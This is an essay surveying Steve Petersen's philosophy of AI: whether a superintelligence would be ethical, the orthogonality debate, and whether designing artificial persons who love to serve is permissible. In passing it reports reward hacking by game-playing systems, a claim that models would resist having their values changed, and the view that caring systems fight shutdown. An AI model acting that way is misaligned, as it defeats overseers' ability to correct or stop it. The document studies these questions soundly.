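Even if a machine respects its designer's intentions, the designer might be bad. Petersen imagines a mad scientist who plans to turn everything and everyone into paperclips as revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. He answers that the scientist has predecessors too, and that the machine will see no sharp line between her goals and those of other humans, so it will take them all into account. Many of these goals conflict, but the machine can reconcile them in the same way it already has to reconcile its own.

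Petersen thinks that looking for coherence among all creatures' goals "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". He finds impartial reasoning of this kind in John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. This reasoning is also close to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a friendly AI should do what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought longer. A superintelligence would be exceptionally good at this reasoning, and so would be superethical.

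Gibbard's Caligula could accept much of this argument. He could agree that no sharp line divides him from other people and still want everyone to suffer, himself included, which would make him impartial but no kinder. Petersen can reply that Caligula has already settled on his goal. A machine that hadn't settled on one would find very few creatures that want to suffer and a great many that don't, and it would be hard to reconcile a love of suffering with what most of them want.

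The reply works only if the machine treats other creatures' goals as candidates for its own. A machine could have accurate beliefs about human goals without adopting any of them, just as Caligula knows what his victims want and uses that knowledge to make them miserable. The second and third steps were supposed to explain how a machine gets from knowing about goals to having them, so if they fail, the fourth fails too.

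Even if they succeed and everyone's goals get some weight, Sidgwick's point about separate individuals raises another problem. Coherence reasoning resolves a conflict by giving up whatever fits worst. A man who gives up the piano to have more time for chess gets to enjoy the chess, but if a machine gives up on one person's goals because they clash with those of two others, that person may get nothing in return. Many philosophers reject utilitarianism for this reason. The problem is less damaging to Petersen's argument than Caligula is, because a machine that made this mistake would at least be trying to serve everyone. But the most coherent combination of everyone's goals might still be unfair.

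### Simple goals and the 30% estimate

Petersen's argument doesn't cover goals so simple that a machine has no need to learn them. He is "at least a bit inclined" to think that no superintelligence could have such a goal, because a goal may get part of its content from the possible ways of achieving it, and a superintelligence would have a great many ways of achieving anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related argument that real agents use many values at once to narrow down an astronomical number of options, and that an obsession with a single goal would confine a machine to a very small niche. But Petersen can also imagine that programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to exact tolerances, and that this simple goal would be enough to get a superintelligence going.

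The way companies train AI gives this worry some support. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that most state-of-the-art systems, including commercial language models, go through some form of reinforcement learning, in which developers choose what to reward independently of how skilled the system becomes. Even large models capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximize something as simple as a video game score. Some game-playing systems have found exploits that let them collect rewards by going in circles forever, and they do this very skillfully. Dung treats the reward as the system's final goal, which is a substantial assumption, and leaves open whether a simple reward could produce the full range of a superintelligence's abilities.

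It is unclear whether language models have goals that could become coherent. In an autumn 2025 interview with The 92 Report, Petersen was sympathetic to the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of them as "cognitively rich and conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want very little. If Frankish is right, a well-behaved chatbot is poor evidence that coherent goals become ethical ones. A commenter in the LessWrong thread had the opposite impression, that to the extent current models care about things, they care the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder and would resist being changed so that they stopped caring.

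Even for complex goals, Petersen's conclusion requires several plausible claims to all be true, which is why he gave it only about a 30% chance. He didn't show a calculation, but multiplying probabilities can produce a similar figure. The five principles he takes from Bostrom, his addition about predecessors and his claim about ethical reasoning make seven claims. If each had an 84% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be 0.84⁷, or about 29.5%. The claims aren't really independent, and they aren't equally strong. If the five principles each had a 95% chance and the last two claims each had a 50% chance, the total would be about 19%, still assuming independence.

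Petersen thought 30% was enough to change how donors should divide their money. If a donor put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on the assumption that no superintelligence would be ethical automatically, Petersen's estimate would lower it to 7%. That might move some grants, but most of the risk would remain. He conceded that it was "hardly a triumph" to show that the opposing view was only 70% probable, and he agreed with Bostrom that we should proceed very carefully.

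### The debate over orthogonality

The chapter is about what is likely, so it doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which it never mentions by name. In 2020 Petersen wrote that an AI without our evolutionary history "is free to have any goal".

The philosophers Müller and Cannon challenge Bostrom's orthogonality thesis more directly. They argue that if people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and should notice that single-mindedly making paperclips isn't worthwhile. They conclude that the thesis is false if "intelligence" means what the argument for existential risk needs it to mean. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, though he left some questions about objective morality open.

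Dung answers Müller and Cannon by distinguishing the ability to reconsider a goal from the motive to change it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers without wanting to act on them. And if it wants paperclips, it has a reason to go on wanting them. Dung cites Petersen's 2020 paper for this second point, which puts Petersen on Bostrom's side of the debate.

Dung also considers an argument that Häggström put forward in 2018. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if sincere moral judgments always motivate, it would act on them. Dung replies that philosophers who think moral judgments always motivate usually mean this as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Dung does not find this comforting, because these philosophers would say that a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips never sincerely judged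 killing to be wrong.

Peter Railton's view is the closest to Petersen's in this debate. Railton suggests that learning to respond to ethical considerations and learning to respond to evidence may have a common root, so a machine could not easily become very intelligent without learning both. Dung notes that this view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it makes an immoral superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible, but that it would still undermine the case for existential risk. Both points also apply to Petersen's argument.

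Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon, Railton, and Häggström doesn't quite fit Petersen's 2017 chapter. Petersen's machine doesn't yet know what its goal is, and it has a motive to think about it because it can't choose a plan until it knows. But Dung's reply would apply once the machine settled on a goal. If it did so before taking anyone else's goals into account, it would have no reason to reconsider.

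### Petersen's later view

Petersen soon lost confidence that his argument offered much protection. In a footnote to his 2020 paper, he called it "the best comfort I could concoct" and said the comfort was "pretty cold". He wrote there that he "went into the literature skeptical, and came out scared".

Petersen signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium on developing more powerful AI systems. In a New York Post column on April 1, he described his reaction to Bostrom's work as stages of grief. His reply to Bostrom was denial, and the years since had been a mixture of bargaining, depression and acceptance. He warned readers that an AI would not want the things our biology happens to make us want. He didn't suggest in the column that a machine might come to care about those things by recognizing us as its predecessors.

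By the time of his interview with The 92 Report, Petersen counted himself among the "so called Doomers", though not quite as much of one as Yudkowsky. He thought that AIs with their own goals would be very unlikely to have goals compatible with human flourishing. The spring after ChatGPT came out had been his lowest point since graduate school, but he had since found "a little more hope", partly because his work on agency suggested that dangerous AI might be further off than he had feared. He admitted that this could be wishful thinking.

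## Designing artificial people who want to serve

Petersen's superethical argument is about whether a machine would take our goals into account. In earlier work, *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he argued that we may sometimes give a machine goals that suit us, even if the machine is a person. He thinks an artificial being could be a person in every way that matters morally, that its makers could design it to love work we find unpleasant, and that they would not wrong it by doing so.

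Petersen uses "person" as philosophers since John Locke have, to mean a being with certain mental abilities, whatever its species. E.T. would therefore be a person, with the same moral standing as us. Petersen calls a person that someone built an "artificial person", whether it is made of metal or flesh.

Petersen distinguishes his artificial servants' work from slavery, which he takes to involve forcing people to work against their will. The servants would want to do their work from the start, as a retriever wants to fetch. He thinks it would be wrong to rewrite the desires of someone who already exists. Nobody would own the servants. A family could pay for the creation of a laundry robot, much as people pay an obstetrician to help bring a baby into the world, but the robot would be free to leave.

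Some philosophers doubt that artificial people are possible. Steve Torrance, for example, argues that only organic creatures could have the relevant moral properties. Petersen suspects this doubt rests on the idea that a thing can't have its own purposes if someone else designed it. He replies that our moral standing would then depend on whether God or evolution designed us. Breeders gave retrievers their desire to fetch, but anyone who has spent time with one can see that the dog itself wants to fetch.

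### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can make almost any kind of person at the push of a button. He asks which buttons we may push, starting with the least controversial.

One button on Petersen's imagined machine combines your DNA with your partner's and grows the baby in an artificial uterus. The result is a person like any other, and the method isn't very different from in vitro fertilization and surrogacy. The button beside it makes a robot with interests much like ours. If what a person is made of doesn't matter morally, pushing that button is permissible too.

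Other buttons make "enhanced" people, who are immune to the lure of tobacco or take unusual pleasure in sculpting or mathematics. Parents work hard to instill such tastes, but building them in might seem to take away the person's freedom. In response, Petersen imagines that, hundreds of millions of years from now, natural selection has given humans the same tastes. Those humans would presumably be as free as we are. The Person-o-Matic can make a molecule-for-molecule copy of one of them. If the evolved human is free and the copy isn't, then two identical people can differ in freedom because of how they came into existence, which Petersen finds hard to believe.

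The next button makes someone who likes nothing more than making other people happy. Evolution might produce people like this too, and again a copy would be no less free. But this person is plainly a servant to everyone nearby. The most controversial buttons make people who love to look after your children in particular, or to drive passengers safely, or to fold clean laundry.

Petersen relies on the claim that if two people have equally strong desires, one to sculpt and the other to do laundry, they are equally free. This seems right if freedom depends only on how a person's mind works now.

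A bigger problem with the comparison to evolved humans is that making an exact copy of a person may be less innocent than giving birth to the original, even though both have the same thoughts and abilities. Natural selection has no intentions, and the parents of an evolved altruist don't choose her desires, but whoever pushes the laundry button chooses another person's desires for their own convenience. Freedom itself might also depend on history, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of how it was made.

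### Happy slaves

The philosopher Mark Walker imagined a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, whose highest goal is to look after your children and who begs for the chance. Walker considers it a happy slave, because its makers have deprived it of the ability to choose its own plan of life. Petersen replies that a robot with an equally strong desire to sculpt would be no freer, so someone who objects only to the nanny must have a reason other than its lack of freedom.

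Immanuel Kant held that we must never use a person merely as a means. This allows us to use shopkeepers as a means to get groceries, as long as we respect their own ends. The laundry robot's own end is to do laundry. Petersen presents followers of Kant with a dilemma. If the robot can't be autonomous, giving it our laundry wrongs nobody, just as with a washing machine. If it can be autonomous, respecting its autonomy means letting it do the laundry.

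This is a good answer about how to treat the robot once it exists, but Walker also objects that someone else decided beforehand what it would want. Petersen replies that evolution gave us strong desires too, and we can still reflect on them. Gandhi, for example, reasoned himself into fasting. An artificial person could likewise decide to give up laundry, and Petersen says that forcing it to continue would then be slavery. If it still loved laundry but there was none left to do, we would have to dirty some clothes for it.

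The right to quit protects a robot less than it seems to. Petersen expects that a well-designed robot would find rejecting its task at least as hard as we find giving up food or sex. Few people manage that, and a designer who profits from the robot's work has an incentive to make quitting even harder.

### The launderer and the sculptor

A life spent doing laundry might be happy but unfulfilling. John Stuart Mill thought that the pleasures of the intellect were higher than those of the senses, and that it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. His test was to ask people who had experienced both kinds of pleasure which they preferred. Petersen points out that someone who loves laundry might try both and prefer laundry to Shakespeare. Mill went by what the majority preferred, which is worse, because the answer would then depend on how many people of each type came out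 of the Person-o-Matic.

But even if a sculptor's life would be better, it is hard to see whom we would harm by pushing the laundry button. The launderer couldn't have been a sculptor instead, because a person with such different desires from the start would have been someone else. The launderer's only alternative was not to exist, and the launderer is glad to be alive. This is an example of what philosophers call the nonidentity problem, in which an act can seem wrong because it leads to a worse life than another act would have, even though the person living that life has no complaint.

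Petersen is willing to accept that an act can be wrong if it produces less well-being overall, even if it harms no one in particular. On that view, it may be wrong to make the launderer instead of the sculptor. If the sculptor's life is worth 10 and the launderer's is worth 6, choosing the launderer loses 4. But if we can push both buttons, the total is 16, and making the launderer adds a worthwhile life without replacing a better one.

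A critic could answer that anyone who has the resources to make two people could make two sculptors, for a total of 20. Petersen replies in *Is it good for them too?* (2016), a chapter on sex robots published in a collection the following year. Walker had compared choosing between slavery and nonexistence to choosing between two punches and one, when the best option is no punches. Petersen says that if the robot's life is worth living, it is more like a kiss than a punch, and it would be foolish to refuse one kiss because someone else might have received two. A rule against creating any life when we could have used the resources to create a better one would also stop most people from having children.

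That is a strong reply to anyone who objects only that the launderer's life could have been better. But it relies on the claim that we may add mediocre but worthwhile lives to the world, which Petersen acknowledged in 2007 is the most controversial step towards what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit never found a way to avoid the conclusion that satisfied him, and Petersen writes that "in general what stumps Parfit stumps me".

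### Effects on everyone else

People who get used to willing servants might become callous towards those who don't want to serve. David Levy similarly argues that we should treat robots well, even if they aren't persons, for the sake of how we treat humans. Petersen replies that we should treat artificial people well because they are people, and that letting them do what they enjoy isn't cruel. He also thinks we can tell different people's tastes apart, as we do when we don't assume that everyone likes haggis just because some people do.

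The haggis comparison is too easy, because an employer could gain far more from believing that the staff enjoy working for nothing than anyone would from believing that everyone likes haggis. Petersen similarly warns that once we could build such robots, we would have strong incentives to find their servitude acceptable, and he notes that thoughtful people once believed they had good reasons for human slavery. He recommends correcting for this bias with a wide margin for error.

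Petersen thinks it would be wrong to push a button that creates a person who wants to kill, whose life will predictably be miserable, or who craves tasks that are dangerous to them. He sometimes feels "that there is something ethically fishy here" even about the buttons he defends. He can't tell whether this feeling is the start of a better objection or something like the fear of crossing a transparent bridge that we know is safe. He gives it little weight because people's gut reactions to those unlike them have a poor record.

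### What the critics attack

In a 2013 analysis for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher reduces Petersen's case to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Other things being equal, it isn't wrong for people to have their deepest desires satisfied.
2. We could create an artificial person whose deepest desire is to serve us.
3. We could give that person the opportunity to serve.
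4. So, other things being equal, it isn't wrong to create such a person.

Danaher thinks the concerns about autonomy and higher pleasures are objections to the first premise, while the concern about callousness is an objection to the conclusion. He finds the argument "somewhat appealing" but isn't ready to endorse it.

The argument's first premise is about satisfying desires, but its conclusion is about creating someone who has them. It is fine to applaud a person who craves applause, but it doesn't follow that we may create people who crave it. Petersen tries to fill this gap by appealing to evolved humans and to the nonidentity problem.

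Bartek Chomanski objects that the makers of robot servants can't avoid showing the vice of manipulativeness. He grants that the servants might do more good than harm, and that on some conceptions of autonomy they would be fully autonomous. Petersen had dismissed appeals to vice in 2007 because they don't explain why the act is vicious. Chomanski can answer that we already condemn manipulation in other cases, such as highly effective subliminal messages. Petersen could reply that those messages divert people from aims they already have, and that before a servant is made there is nobody to divert. But this reply addresses harm to the servant, and an attitude can be objectionable even if it harms no one.

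Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object to what the servant wants. Their Robo-Jeeves is a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He is his owner's moral equal but doesn't see himself that way, and they blame his designers for this lack of self-respect. His desires also depend entirely on his owner's. If his owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Robo-Jeeves must too. The objection is convincing for Robo-Jeeves but weaker for the launderer, who loves laundry for its own sake and needn't defer to anyone.

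Schwitzgebel and Garza also challenge the idea that an artificial person's history doesn't matter. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off on a three-day plunge into the Sun to collect scientific data, a mission it ecstatically enjoys. Second Probe has robot parents, goes to robot school, considers other ways of life and eventually chooses the same mission. The two may end up identical except for their memories, yet Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more freely. They conclude that an AI able to reflect on its values needs time and experience in which it might change them.

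Petersen could accept most of this. His evolved humans have childhoods, and so could the people the Person-o-Matic makes. If a launderer grew up, tried other lives and still chose laundry, we could hardly complain that it had no chance to explore. But a manufacturer would have much less reason to make launderers if many of them might choose other work.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) more directly challenges the claim that an exact copy must be equally free. Bales holds that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relations to others. One of Bales's arguments uses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not industrious until a dean hypnotizes her into being psychologically just like Ann. Most of us would say that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has severely damaged Beth's autonomy. Similarly, Bales argues, we fail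 to respect people's agency if we instill desires in them because those desires serve us. This argument would apply to the launderer as well as to Robo-Jeeves.

But Beth had other desires before the dean interfered, and Petersen agrees that overwriting them is wrong. Her case shows that history can matter, but not that a person who never had any other desires is unfree. Bales largely assumes a theory of autonomy on which a perfect copy can be less free than the original, while Petersen thinks it obviously can't.

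Bales has stronger replies to two of Petersen's other points. Labradors have many desires that have nothing to do with us, and often want to fetch more than we want them to, unlike servants who want only to serve. Bales also replies that nonidentity doesn't excuse everything. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. Petersen had already conceded that an act can be wrong without harming anyone, but the reason he considered was lost well-being. In Kavka's case, adding a worthwhile life doesn't make up for what the parents do. Petersen can still say that the child, unlike the launderer, will want to be free, so how much the case proves depends on whether being content with servitude makes it better or worse.

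### The sex robots chapter

In *Is it good for them too?*, Petersen extends his view to robots designed for sex. He asks only whether this life would be bad for the robot, and leaves aside what such robots might do to society. He argues that a robot could enjoy its life and get what it wanted. If a good life also requires intellectual achievement, it could write erotic poetry or do research in psychology. He would ban ownership of robots that are persons, but might let a robot owe the cost of its own manufacture, with the option of bankruptcy. He also foresees abuses, such as a designer who makes a robot feel pain when it goes too long without sex.

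The chapter goes further than his first paper in one respect. In 2007, critics compared robot servants to the humans in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* who are engineered to embrace menial work. Petersen answered that it is hard to explain why engineering such humans is wrong, and that the available explanations don't apply to robots. By 2016 he accepted that designing a robot or a human for sexual service was not inherently wrong. He wouldn't choose this for his own children, though he found it hard to say why. If reasonable people continued to disagree, he favored caution, because creating a new race of slaves would be far worse than missing out on some happy robots.

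### Which machines really care

None of this matters for a machine that has no moral standing. In 2007, Petersen suspected that serious moral consideration could begin with the capacity to learn, since a learner compares how things are with how it wants them to be. His 2025 talk at the University of Hong Kong, *Desire homuncularism*, sets a more demanding standard, that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. A homunculus is a little person. Petersen takes this idea from Daniel Dennett's late work and from Terrence Deacon, who traces purpose back to physical processes that help keep each other going.

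Petersen contrasts a corporation with a volunteer club. A corporation can replace an employee and keep its goal of making a profit. When a club gains or loses members, its goals shift, because they come from what the members want. He thinks minds are like clubs in this respect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a complex model of the game but doesn't seem to care about winning, and the same may be true of large language models. When Petersen's students raised a version of the intuition that AIs can't have minds because they are programmed and not alive, he rejected it. To his "surprise and chagrin", he now sees some truth in it, though he still thinks a machine could care if it had the right organization.

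If Petersen is right, a love of laundry may be harder to install than the Person-o-Matic suggests, because it would have to grow out of simpler desires. Bales's servant, who wants nothing except to serve, might turn out not to care about anything, in which case using it would be no worse than using a washing machine. According to the talk, a system that is indifferent to its goals should be easier to shut down safely, while one that really cares about them is more likely to fight for them. So the robots we could wrong by making them our servants would also tend to be the hardest to control.
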